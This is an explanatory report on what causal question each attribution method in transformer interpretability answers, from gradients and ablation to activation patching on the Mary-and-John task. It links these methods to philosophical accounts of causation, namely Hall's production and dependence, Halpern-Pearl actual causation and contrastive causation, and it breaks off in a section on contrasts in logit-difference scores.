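# What Causal Question Does Each Attribution Method Answer About a Model's Behavior?

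## What does it mean to attribute a model's behavior to something?

In machine learning, attribution means assigning responsibility for a model's output to the things that went into it. An attribution method takes a model, an output (or an average over many outputs) and a list of candidates, and gives each candidate a number for its share of the responsibility.

A model's behavior can be attributed to very different kinds of things. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model will usually continue with "Mary". *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three targets of attribution. Input attribution scores how much each word of the prompt mattered, such as the second "John". Component attribution scores the internal parts of the network.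 Training-data attribution scores the examples the model learned from, most directly by retraining the model without one example to see what changes. Training data explains how a network got its weights, the numbers set by training. Input and component attribution take the weights as given and explain what the finished network does with a prompt. The disputes over gradients, ablations and patching covered here are about finished networks, so the rest of this report leaves out training data.

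Researchers were first interested in attributing a model's behavior to its inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces this interest to the rise of large neural networks and the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" As models began to generalize more widely, some researchers wanted to know how a network solves a whole class of problems, so they began studying its parts.

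### From a prompt to a score for the next word

Most language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The network keeps one vector for each position in the text and adds to it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, a name now in common use. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added.

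Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, uses them to sum transformed copies of the stream at those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer then applies a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a learned weighted sum of its inputs. The resulting number scales a fixed vector, which the MLP adds to the stream. A component's activation is the value it takes on a particular prompt, whether that is a neuron's single number or a head's output vector.

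At the last position, the network scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token by multiplying the final stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token whose logit is k higher than another's is e^k times as likely.

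Because everything in the stream got there by addition, the logit of a token w is itself a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

logit(w) = u(w) · (token vector + output of every head + output of every MLP)

Here u(w) is the unembedding vector for w, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Every component has its own term, but these terms are not quite a complete attribution. Most transformers rescale the stream just before the unembedding by a factor that depends on the whole stream, so the terms add up exactly only if that factor stays at its actual value. The larger problem is that a head's output also feeds every later layer that reads the stream, so changing the head may change other terms in the sum. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*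 (2026) ranks heads by terms of this kind but, for both reasons, does not assume that the terms add up to the effect of intervening on the heads.

Heads and neurons can be hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues report. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then treat those directions, called learned features, as components too.

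### Mary or John

The sentence about the drink comes from a task that much of this work starts with. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named the task indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The paper fills 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence mentions two people, then repeats one of them as the giver, and the correct continuation is the other person's name. One can solve the task by listing the names so far, removing any that occurs twice, and saying the one that remains.

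Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) explains that a nearly identical average makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

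The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, though, and the logit difference leaves out nearly all of the probability that went to other continuations. If a head raised the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally by pushing the model toward names in general, its direct contribution to the difference would be zero. Using this measure therefore means choosing to explain why the model favors "Mary" over "John" rather than why it predicts a name at all.

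Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to 26 heads. Three of these, which they call name mover heads, matter most here. They sit in the later layers, put most of their weight on "Mary" when the model is about to produce the next word, and copy that name toward the output. To check that the heads copy names generally, the researchers calculated what each would write if all its weight fell on a given name. For all three heads, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

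The task is still used, even though GPT-2 small is tiny compared with current models. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with earlier findings.

### A network as a causal model

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, called attribution "an inherently causal question" and pointed out that a neural network already has the form of a structural causal model. That is a standard object in the theory of causation. It consists of some variables whose values come from outside, further variables inside the model, and for each inside variable a function that fixes its value from the values of others. In a language model the prompt comes from outside. The activations and logits are the inside variables, and the functions are the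 network's own computations. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, put it in a phrase: "the compute graph is the causal graph". (They add that this is no claim about whether networks reason causally. A thermostat has a causal structure too.)

An intervention on such a model, written do(a := v), replaces the function that normally sets the variable a with the constant v. The model then recomputes everything downstream of a as usual and leaves everything upstream unchanged. An investigator can therefore run the same prompt twice, once untouched and once with a set to v, and any difference in the output is due to that change. Comparing the original prompt with another on which a happens to equal v would not isolate the effect of a, because the two prompts may differ in many other ways.

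*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure and set the small-scale variables exactly. Anyone with access to a network's weights can read every variable and set any of them to any value. The paper concedes that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They are written out in its weights, but no human can comprehend them.

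So an attribution score summarizes an enormous set of known causal facts as one number per component. There is more than one way to do this, and someone has to choose which variable to set, what value to set it to, and what else may change in response. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes the choice of replacement values part of the definition of the quantity measured, since results on the Mary-and-John task can depend on that choice.

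### Four ways to keep score

Most common methods fall into four families. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as an input or activation moves very slightly from its actual value. Contribution methods split the output into a sum and credit each component with its own term. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a neutral value, such as zero or an average, and measures the change in the output. Activation patching instead uses the same component's activation from a chosen second prompt, such as one with the names swapped.

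Patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component, so researchers often use a hybrid method, attribution patching, which estimates the result from gradients. A method built to approximate another can agree with it very well. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching and full patching shared 95% of their top 20 heads, and their effect sizes correlated at 0.983.

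Methods from different families have no such reason to agree, as we can see in a network small enough to check by hand. The network has three components, a, b and c, and its output is y = a + b + c. Component b equals 1.5 − a when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. On the prompt of interest, a is 2 and c is 1, so b is 0 and y is 3. On a second prompt, a is 1.6, b is again 0 and c is still 1.

| Component | Gradient of y | Own term in the sum | Drop in y after setting it to zero | Drop in y after setting it to its value on the second prompt |
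|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every entry in the table is correct, although the methods rank the components differently. Splitting the sum ranks a first. Setting components to zero ranks c first, because when a goes to zero, b jumps to 1.5 and offsets most of the loss. The gradient is the same for all three, and patching attributes the whole effect to a.

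The same thing happens in real models. McGrath and colleagues scored every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, on prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For a contribution score, they passed each layer's output directly through the unembedding. For an ablation score, they replaced that output with the same layer's output on other prompts and recorded the change in the leading token's logit. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the contribution score implied. They had expected it to lower the logit by at least that much, since ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Outside the late layers, the two scores were only weakly correlated.

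Some researchers now pick a method with this in mind. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for the attention heads that resolve contradictions between the worked examples in a prompt, and rejects patching as a way to find them. If an earlier head detects the contradiction, replacing its activation with one from a prompt without a contradiction leaves nothing to resolve. The output improves, so the earlier head gets a high score even though it doesn't resolve contradictions.

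Ablation can understate what a component contributes, so it can't settle every disagreement between attribution methods. It is often treated as the standard because it changes the network and measures the effect, and a university course page, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, rates it as "ground truth" among methods for scoring inputs. Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, the three name movers have the largest positive direct effect on the logit difference, and the copying test shows that they carry the name to the output. Yet when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads carried the name instead.

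Ablating the heads that copied "Mary" to the output hardly changes the model's behavior, yet those heads have a larger direct effect than any others. Neither result is a calculation error, because a component can produce an output even if removing it would make almost no difference to whether that output occurs. Philosophers were debating causes like this long before transformers existed.

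## What is the difference between producing an outcome and making a difference to it?

Most causes both produce their effects and make a difference to them. When someone knocks a glass off a table, the push starts a chain of events that ends with the glass in pieces, and without the push the glass would still be whole. Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) argues that these are two different relations, production and dependence. Production means that the cause helps bring about the effect through a chain of intermediate steps, and dependence means that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Either can hold without the other, and the word "cause" is used for both.

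Other philosophers had already argued for two concepts of causation. *A Tale of Two Effects* (Hitchcock 2001) refers to a "cottage industry" of such papers, including one by Elliott Sober from 1985. Hall's version, which became especially influential, starts with the theory that causation is simply dependence and an example in which a boy and a girl throw rocks.

### The bottle

On the simplest theory, an event c is a cause of a separate event e if both happened and e would not have happened without c. David Hume stated a version of this in 1748, lawyers use it as the "but-for" test, and David Lewis made it a formal theory in 1973. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, call the approach the "clear favorite" among philosophers who want to explain causation through what happens and the laws of nature.

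Hall evaluates "had c not happened" by changing the world only at the time of c, as little as possible, and letting the laws run forward from there. This prevents us from reasoning backward that without thunder there would have been no lightning, and concluding that thunder causes lightning. An intervention on a structural causal model works the same way, since it leaves everything upstream unchanged. Hall also uses "a cause" broadly, so the causes of a forest fire include the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning, even though people wouldn't usually mention the oxygen.

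Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle while Billy stands by, ready to throw his own if she doesn't. She throws, Billy puts his rock down, and hers shatters the bottle. Her throw caused the shattering, even though the bottle would have shattered without it. This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced.

Lewis answered this by counting c as a cause of e if a chain of dependences leads from c to e, even when e doesn't depend on c directly. Once Billy has put his rock down, the shattering depends on Suzy's rock being in the air, and the rock is in the air only because she threw it, so her throw counts as a cause of the shattering.

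The answer fails if Billy throws too. Both aim well, but Suzy's rock arrives a split second earlier, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. The shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because if her rock had vanished on the way, Billy's would have broken the bottle. So no chain of dependences connects her throw to the shattering. Philosophers call this late preemption, and it is still a problem for theories of causation.

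If both rocks hit the bottle together and either would have been enough to break it, this is a case of overdetermination. McDonnell's *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* gives the example of a firing squad of eight in which every bullet is deadly. The prisoner's death depends on the squad's firing, but not on any one member's shot. Lewis had no clear intuition about whether each shot is a cause, and was willing to accept whatever the best overall theory implied. Preemption is a more serious problem for the simple theory because there is no similar doubt about what caused the bottle to break when Suzy's rock hits it before Billy's arrives.

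### Rescuing Suzy

Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later and in a slightly different way. So one might say she caused the shattering because she made a difference to when and how it happened. Lewis later developed this idea in his "influence" account of causation. Roughly, an event c influences an event e if a range of changes to when or how c happened would have led to corresponding changes in e, and c causes e if a chain of influence connects them.

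Hall thinks this approach cannot succeed. It counts too many things as causes, since a gust of wind that nudges Suzy's rock also changes how the bottle shatters. Lewis had earlier rejected a similar proposal because, as McDonnell recounts, it would make a dog barking in the distance a cause of a window's breaking. The approach also misses some real causes, as Hall shows with an example from Stephen Yablo. Billy throws a Smart Rock with sensors, an engine and instructions to make the bottle shatter exactly how and when it actually does. If Suzy's rock had strayed at all, the Smart Rock would have intervened and produced an identical shattering. Her rock doesn't stray, so it breaks the bottle, but her throw makes no difference to the time or manner of the breaking.

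A more promising repair is to trace the events between cause and effect. An unbroken sequence of events connects Suzy's throw to the shattering, while Billy's rock was still in the air when the bottle broke. Under the principle Hall calls Locality, a sequence of intermediate causes, continuous in space and time, connects each cause to its effect.

As another repair, Lewis suggested that whether one event causes another should depend on the process between them and the laws of nature, not on what else is happening nearby. Hall calls this principle Intrinsicness. Suzy's throw, the flight of her rock and the shattering are much the same whether Billy joins in or stays home. If he stays home, the shattering depends on her throw, so her throw should also count as a cause when he joins in.

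Hall doesn't work out either repair in full. The principles they assume matter most to his argument. Lewis's chains assume Transitivity, the principle that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. The repair for late preemption assumes Locality or Intrinsicness. Both repairs are meant to save a theory built on a fourth principle, which Hall calls Dependence: if one event depends on a separate event, the second is a cause of the first. Preemption shows only that dependence isn't necessary for causation. Hall's next example challenges the claim that it is sufficient.

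### The bomber

In an example from Hall, Suzy is flying a bomber toward a target, and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot. Suzy doesn't notice, and she bombs the target. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down, and the target wouldn't have been bombed.

This is double prevention, because Billy's shot prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. The bombing depends on the shot, so by Dependence the shot is a cause. Hall reports that people's judgments varied a lot when he asked around informally. He therefore leaves intuition aside and checks the verdict against the other three principles.

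It conflicts with Locality, because the dogfight can take place hundreds of miles from Suzy with nothing passing between them. Some philosophers reply that a chain of absences connects them, such as Enemy's failure to approach and his failure to fire. Hall answers that even if absences have locations, these lie where Enemy would have met Suzy, which need not be on her actual route because she might have swerved. Treating this as a rare case of action at a distance doesn't help, because even the ordinary laws of collisions would then permit it. One collision between two balls can prevent a second collision that would have prevented a third.

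Hall brings out the conflict with Intrinsicness by adding that Enemy was waiting for radio instructions. In one version of the story, his base would have ordered him to attack the nearest target, which was Suzy, and in another it would have ordered him home. Billy's shot, Suzy's flight and the bombing are exactly alike in both versions, but the bombing depends on the shot only in the first. To keep both principles, one would have to count the intentions of officers at a distant base among the causes of the bombing, which Hall thinks is ridiculous.

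Transitivity also leads to implausible conclusions. That morning, Enemy's alarm clock got him out of bed in time for his patrol. Without the alarm, Billy would have had nobody to shoot, and without Billy's shot there would have been no bombing. By transitivity, the alarm clock helped cause the bombing, although it only created a threat that Billy then removed. In another of Hall's examples, Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, trips over a tree root and arrives too late. The breaking depends on his tripping, and his tripping depends on his running, so transitivity implies that he helped to break the window by running to stop her.

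The same conflicts arise for a fifth principle, Omissions, which holds that an event's failure to occur can be a cause or an effect. A plant's death depends on the gardener's failure to water it, but no continuous process connects the two. And if dependence on an absence were always enough for causation, one cause of Hall's typing would be that no meteorite hit his house.

Hall concludes that all five principles are true, but of different relations. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production, while Dependence and Omissions are true of dependence. Suzy's throw produces the shattering although the shattering doesn't depend on it, and the bombing depends on Billy's shot although the shot doesn't produce it. The distinction is easy to miss because the two relations usually occur together.

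Producing an outcome and making a difference to it also have different uses. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and it will certainly win if you sit on the bench but probably lose if you play. You could help produce a victory only by playing, but you should stay on the bench, because a decision should be based on how the result depends on what you do. Explanations can call for either relation. If someone asks what led up to the window breaking, the answer is that Suzy threw a rock, but if they ask why it broke even though Billy had set out to stop her, the answer is that he tripped.

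Hall admits a gap in his argument. He has shown that Dependence and Omissions each conflict with the other three principles, but not that the principles in each group belong together. He adopts two concepts of causation because that is the most conservative hypothesis left. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, would go further and look for the many ways events can be bound together, rather than for a single causal relation.

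### What is production?

Dependence needs little further analysis. Production is harder to analyze, and Hall says he is much more confident in the distinction than in his account of production.

The account begins with easy cases. Pick a moment before the effect and look for a set of events that would have been enough, meaning that if only those events had occurred at that moment, the effect would still have followed. Then drop any members that aren't needed. If exactly one such minimal set exists at every moment leading up to the effect, its members are the producers. (Hall also requires that tracing the producers back one step at a time leads to the same events.)

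With both rocks in the air there are two minimal sets, Suzy's throw and Billy's throw, so this isn't an easy case. Hall then looks for an easy case that matches part of the actual events. If Suzy throws alone, the same throw, flight and shattering occur, so by Intrinsicness her throw is a producer in the original case too. Billy's throw doesn't qualify this way, because if he throws alone, his rock reaches an intact bottle, which never happened in the original case. His shot at Enemy isn't a producer either, because the events on Suzy's side are enough for the bombing by themselves.

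Hall's account covers only deterministic worlds without backward causation or causes that act across a gap in time. It also relies on similarity without defining how similar two processes must be. Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, for example, so Suzy's rock never flies exactly as it would have if Billy hadn't thrown.

We can't always tell production from dependence without first deciding how finely to describe the mechanism. Imagine a box that sends out a signal only when it receives signals from both c and d. Both seem to produce the output. But suppose that inside the box, the signal from d works only by blocking something that would have stopped the signal from c. Then d's role is double prevention. Hall says that d produces the output at one level of description but not at the other, and that the context settles which level is in use.

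Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe offered a more physical account, in which causal processes carry a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum, and interact by exchanging it. Their theories handle preemption easily, because Suzy's rock transfers momentum to the bottle and Billy's doesn't. But an absence can't transfer momentum, so the theories don't cover the case of the unwatered plant.

How serious that problem is depends on what the theory is for. Glynn describes Dowe's distinction between finding out from science what actual cases of causation have in common and capturing what people mean by causal words. Physical theories have the first aim, so a mismatch with everyday talk about gardeners doesn't refute them. Relevance is more troublesome for them. The dog's bark also delivers a little energy to the window, and the energy transfer alone doesn't explain why we should ignore the bark.

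### Holding other facts in place

Hall's two concepts don't seem to cover one kind of case. Suppose a second fighter is escorting Suzy and would have shot Enemy down if Billy hadn't. Billy's shot doesn't produce the bombing, and now the bombing doesn't depend on it either, but we are still inclined to give Billy some of the credit. Hall tentatively suggests, following Yablo, that this is because we hold fixed the fact that the second escort didn't fire. If neither escort had fired, there would have been no bombing.

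Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, build a general definition of "actual causation" on this idea. They want to know which events caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, and they test for dependence while holding chosen other facts in place. The simplest version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. It has three conditions:

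1. The suspected cause and the effect both actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold them at their actual values and change the suspected cause, the effect no longer happens.
3. The suspected cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a cigarette may cause a fire, but dropping a cigarette and sneezing doesn't count as a cause.

A variable held in place under the second condition is a witness. (Halpern's formal witness also includes the alternative value of the cause.)

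For the bottle, Halpern uses a structural causal model with a variable for each throw, each hit and the shattering:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy doesn't hit

Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at the bottle, but only Suzy's hits it. If we remove Suzy's throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock doesn't hit (the witness), neither rock hits the bottle and it stays whole, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, the bottle shatters whichever other facts we hold fixed, so his throw isn't a cause.

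The version in *Causes and Explanations* is more permissive because it lets an investigator set the other variables to values they didn't actually have. The investigator can show that Suzy's throw is a cause by supposing that Billy never threw. But supposing that Suzy never threw would make Billy's throw a cause too, so Halpern and Pearl need an extra condition to rule that out. The two versions also differ on overdetermination. If lightning and a dropped match would each have burned down a forest on its own, the permissive version counts each as a cause, while Halpern's 2015 version counts the two together as the cause and each as only a part of it.

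Neither of Hall's concepts matches the 2015 definition exactly:

| Suspected cause | Does the outcome depend on it? | Does it produce the outcome, in Hall's sense? | Is it an actual cause, in Halpern's 2015 sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, when Billy's rock arrives late | No | Yes | Yes |
| Billy's late throw | No | No | No |
| Either throw, when both rocks hit together | No | Yes | Only part of one |
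| Billy's shot at Enemy | Yes | No | Yes |

The shot qualifies because Halpern proves that anything that passes the plain but-for test is an actual cause. No witness is necessary.

Whether an event counts as a cause can depend on which variables the model contains. Suppose an engineer flips a switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives as it would have anyway. If the model has one variable for which track the train takes, flipping the switch isn't a cause of the arrival. But if it has a separate variable for each track, we can hold fixed that the train isn't on the left-hand track while undoing the flip. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern avoids this result by adding a rule against relying on such abnormal situations. Halpern and Pearl see this dependence on the model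 as an advantage, because the debate can then focus on which model describes the situation better.

Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the problem is deeper, because the strategy counterfactual theories use to handle preemption and overdetermination is bound to give wrong results for switches and for one case of double prevention. Halpern discusses another troubling case, from Hitchcock (2007). A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison in place and remove the antidote, the drinker dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival. But without the antidote, the drinker would not have been in danger. Like Enemy's alarm clock, the antidote set off a threat, but unlike the clock, it also neutralized that threat.

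### One relation or two?

Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, try to combine production and dependence into a single definition. They dislike the witness in the bottle case because it requires imagining that Billy misses, although his aim is good in the story. They record the order of events instead. Billy's rock arrived after the bottle had shattered, so his throw didn't produce the shattering.

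Under one definition, c causes e if c produced e and the absence of c would not also have produced e. Counterfactual dependence is stricter because it requires that the absence of c would have produced the absence of e. Suzy's throw in the late preemption case meets the first definition, but the engineer's flip does not, because leaving the switch alone would also have produced the train's arrival.

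The definition has drawbacks. When Billy would throw only if Suzy didn't, the case has the same structure as the switch, so Suzy's throw is a cause only if Billy might have missed. Beckers and Vennekens accept this and add the possibility that he misses to the model. They also allow absences as links in a chain of production, which makes Billy's shot at Enemy a producer of the bombing. That avoids Hall's trouble with the box, but it gives up the local, physical connection that originally set production apart. They report that Hall abandoned the two-concept view in work published in 2007.

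In the draft paper *Productive Causation*, Yuval Abrams (2021) takes the opposite approach and argues that only production is causation. Suppose Suzy turns off the office lights without realizing that Billy is still there, and Charlie comes in and stabs him in the dark. Billy would have seen Charlie coming if the lights had been on. Charlie caused the wound. It also depends on what Suzy did, but for Abrams her action helps explain the wound without being one of its causes. In the same way, a gardener's failure to water a plant explains its death without causing it.

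Hall had anticipated this view. He grants that production seems the more central notion, but replies that dependence serves the purposes we expect causation to serve in explanation and decision-making. Abrams answers that every kind of explanation uses dependence, including explanations in logic and ethics, so its usefulness doesn't make it causal. But Hall and Abrams agree about most of the cases. Both would say that Charlie produced the wound and that the wound depended on the lights. They disagree about whether the second relation should be called "causation", and an investigator could describe the case fully without settling that.

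Linguistic evidence also counts against the idea that "cause" has two meanings. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, a 2022 paper by Phil Corkum argues that if the word were ambiguous, using it in both senses at once should sound odd, as in "she broke the window and the record". But "the ice and the missing guardrail caused the accident" sounds fine. This is stronger evidence against two meanings of the word than against two causal relations, and Hall was willing to speak of two kinds of causation instead of two concepts.

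Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, also keeps the distinction but holds that the world contains a single kind of causal "stuff", which people describe more concretely or more abstractly. In a passage that Abrams quotes, Strevens compares facts about difference-making to facts about a center of mass, which summarize how the mass is distributed without adding anything to it. That would explain why dependence seems to follow from production. The summary is still needed, since someone who wants to prevent an outcome has to know what it depends on. Rival theories haven't settled the matter either. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, surveys the main theories and finds that none fully explains causation in other terms.

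McDonnell's distinction between making a contribution and making a difference sounds like Hall's but divides the cases differently. Something makes a contribution if it changes the outcome at all, so the barking dog contributes to the window's breaking. It makes a difference if it changes the outcome in the particular way that matters in the context. Each member of the firing squad contributes to the prisoner's death, but none makes the difference between death and survival. Unlike Hall's production, contribution isn't transitive in general. For example, an event might change only an object's color, while only the object's momentum affects what happens next.

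McDonnell uses the distinction to explain a puzzle about the tennis player John McEnroe. It can be true that tension caused him to serve awkwardly and false that it caused him to serve, even though both claims are about the same serve. The tension contributed to that serve however we describe it. Whether it made the difference depends on whether we compare the awkward serve with a graceful one or with no serve at all.

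## Why does a causal question need an "instead of what"?

The two claims about McEnroe's serve differ only in what they compare it with. In *Causal Contextualism*, Schaffer uses this case and several others to argue that causal claims always involve such comparisons, though people usually leave them unstated. The alternative is called the contrast, and a causal claim can have one for the effect and another for the cause.

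### Instead of which outcome?

The contrast in the effect is easier to notice. In 1980 Bas van Fraassen pointed out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" contains several questions. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) lists some of them. Why did Adam eat the apple instead of throwing it away? Why did he eat the apple and none of the other fruits? Why was it Adam who ate it, and not Satan? "He was hungry" may answer the first question, but it doesn't answer the second. For van Fraassen, we explain a fact relative to a contrast class, the set of alternatives that didn't come true.

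Peter Lipton calls such an alternative a foil. In *Making a Difference*, he borrows an example about a famine in India. If we ask why India had a famine this year and not in other years, the answer may be this year's drought. But the drought doesn't explain why India had a famine and other countries didn't if those countries had a drought too. The answer may then be that the Indian government failed to store enough food.

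David Lewis proposed that to explain a fact relative to a foil, a cause of the fact must be something that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis visited Monash University in 1979 instead of Oxford, and Monash's invitation passes this test because it could hardly have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that the invitation would still pass if Oxford had invited him too, although it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's own difference condition requires a cause of the fact with nothing corresponding to it on the foil's side. An invitation from Oxford would correspond to the one from Monash, so the explanation works only if Oxford didn't invite him. Lipton admits that this condition is too simple. It doesn't define "corresponding", and it gives no guidance when some differences favor the fact and others favor the foil.

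The condition resembles a controlled experiment, in which two cases differ in one possible cause and in the outcome. Lipton's example is Smith, who had untreated syphilis and developed paresis (a disease of the brain), and Jones, who had neither. Lipton says we would ideally compare Smith with himself as he would have been without paresis. Jones stands in for that version of Smith. Neural network researchers can get closer to this ideal because they can rerun the same prompt through the same network with one activation changed.

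Gijsbers warns that "rather than" can express two different comparisons. Adam could take only one of his options, and a single explanation covers why he took that one rather than another. Smith and Jones could both have become ill, so we need an explanation for each. We can ask why a language model answers a prompt with "Mary" rather than "John", or why it answers that prompt with "Mary" when it answers a similar one with "John". Patching involves both comparisons, since it uses a second prompt.

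A foil also determines what an explanation may take for granted. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. Gijsbers gives the example of a theatergoer who hates contemporary plays and loathes older ones even more. That preference explains the choice of *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but it would be bizarre to offer it as the reason for going to a play at all. Gijsbers uses this example against some philosophers' view that "Why P rather than Q?" just combines "Why P?" and "Why not Q?", because they have to say that the preference separately explains seeing one play and not seeing the other.

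### Instead of which cause?

Whether Jane's moderate smoking caused her lung cancer depends on what it is compared with. Christopher Hitchcock, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), says there is no such thing as the effect of moderate smoking by itself. It causes cancer compared with not smoking, but prevents it compared with heavy smoking. Philosophers had discussed contrasts in causal claims and contrasts in explanations almost entirely separately, and Hitchcock's *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* offered one account of both.

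Schaffer puts a contrast on each side, which gives causation four places:

c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

Roughly, the claim that c rather than c* caused e rather than e* is true if e* would have happened had c* happened. Suppose a railway switch has three settings. "Local" sends a train slowly to the station, "express" sends it there quickly, and "broken" derails it. Someone sets the switch to "local". Choosing "local" rather than "broken" caused the passengers to arrive slowly rather than derail, and choosing "local" rather than "express" caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly. But choosing "local" rather than "express" didn't save them from derailing, because the train would have reached the station on either setting.

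This form also helps with absences, such as the gardener's failure to water the plant, which were a problem for theories of production. Schaffer takes the cause to be something the gardener actually did, such as watching television, and the contrast to be watering the plant. On this reading, the gardener's watching television rather than watering the plant caused it to wilt rather than bloom.

Northcott (2008), in *Causation and contrast classes*, allows a class of alternatives to both the cause and the effect, but holds that causation is well defined only in "uniform" cases, where either all or none of the alternatives to the cause are suitably related to the alternatives to the effect. For example, someone might ask whether setting the switch to "local", rather than to either of the other settings, prevented a derailment. "Broken" would have derailed the train and "express" would not, so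 on this view the question has no answer until someone narrows the class of alternative settings.

### Is the contrast part of causation?

Some philosophers think contrasts matter to explanation but not to causation. Donald Davidson held that causation relates two events however we describe them, while explanation depends on the description. On this view, tension would be a cause of McEnroe's serve whatever the contrast, and the contrast would affect only whether mentioning the tension explains anything. The wording of causal claims is weak evidence for this view. "The short circuit caused the fire" mentions only two events, but a sentence can leave a contrast unstated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "Ann prefers chocolate" mentions only one flavor, yet nobody can prefer chocolate without preferring it to something.

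Others think the contrast affects only whether a causal claim is worth making, not whether it is true. On this view, it is true that oxygen caused the forest fire, but usually not worth saying. Schaffer answers that irrelevant truths don't sound false. If a man keeps announcing that the earth is round, listeners may think he is mad, but they won't deny it, though they will deny that oxygen caused the fire. This argument is weaker than it looks. Montminy and Russo (2015) observe in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* that "caused" often suggests "was the cause", so someone who denies that oxygen caused the fire may mean only that it wasn't the main cause.

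Montminy and Russo accept that causes make a difference but don't think the difference depends on who is talking. On their definition, c causes e if both happened and some relevant alternative to c would have led to a significantly different outcome. The circumstances and general norms about what is normal determine which alternatives are relevant.

The test case is a story of Hitchcock's in which an assassin shouts "Fire!" to his assistant, and the intended victim hears it, ducks and survives. Northcott got the answer that the shout didn't cause the survival by adding that a crowd was about to carry the victim out of range anyway, and the answer that it did by adding that the assassins had plenty of time for a silent signal. Montminy and Russo object that Northcott changed the facts of the story, not the conversation about it. Their objection seems right, and it removes one argument for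 making causation depend on context.

We still need a contrast when we want a number. Montminy and Russo can answer a yes-or-no question by checking whether any relevant alternative would have changed the outcome. But to say how much Jane's smoking raised her risk, we have to say what we are comparing her smoking with, whatever "cause" means. Schaffer concedes that he has no satisfactory account of how a conversation supplies two separate contrasts. Attribution methods don't have this difficulty, because someone has to build both contrasts into the calculation, even if only by accepting a default.

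### The contrasts in a score

The logit difference in the Mary-and-John task puts the contrast in the effect by comparing "Mary" with "John", the foil. Another possible foil is "the", which could also follow "gave a drink to". A head that raises the logits of both names equally and doesn't change the logit of "the" gets credit only when "the" is the foil.

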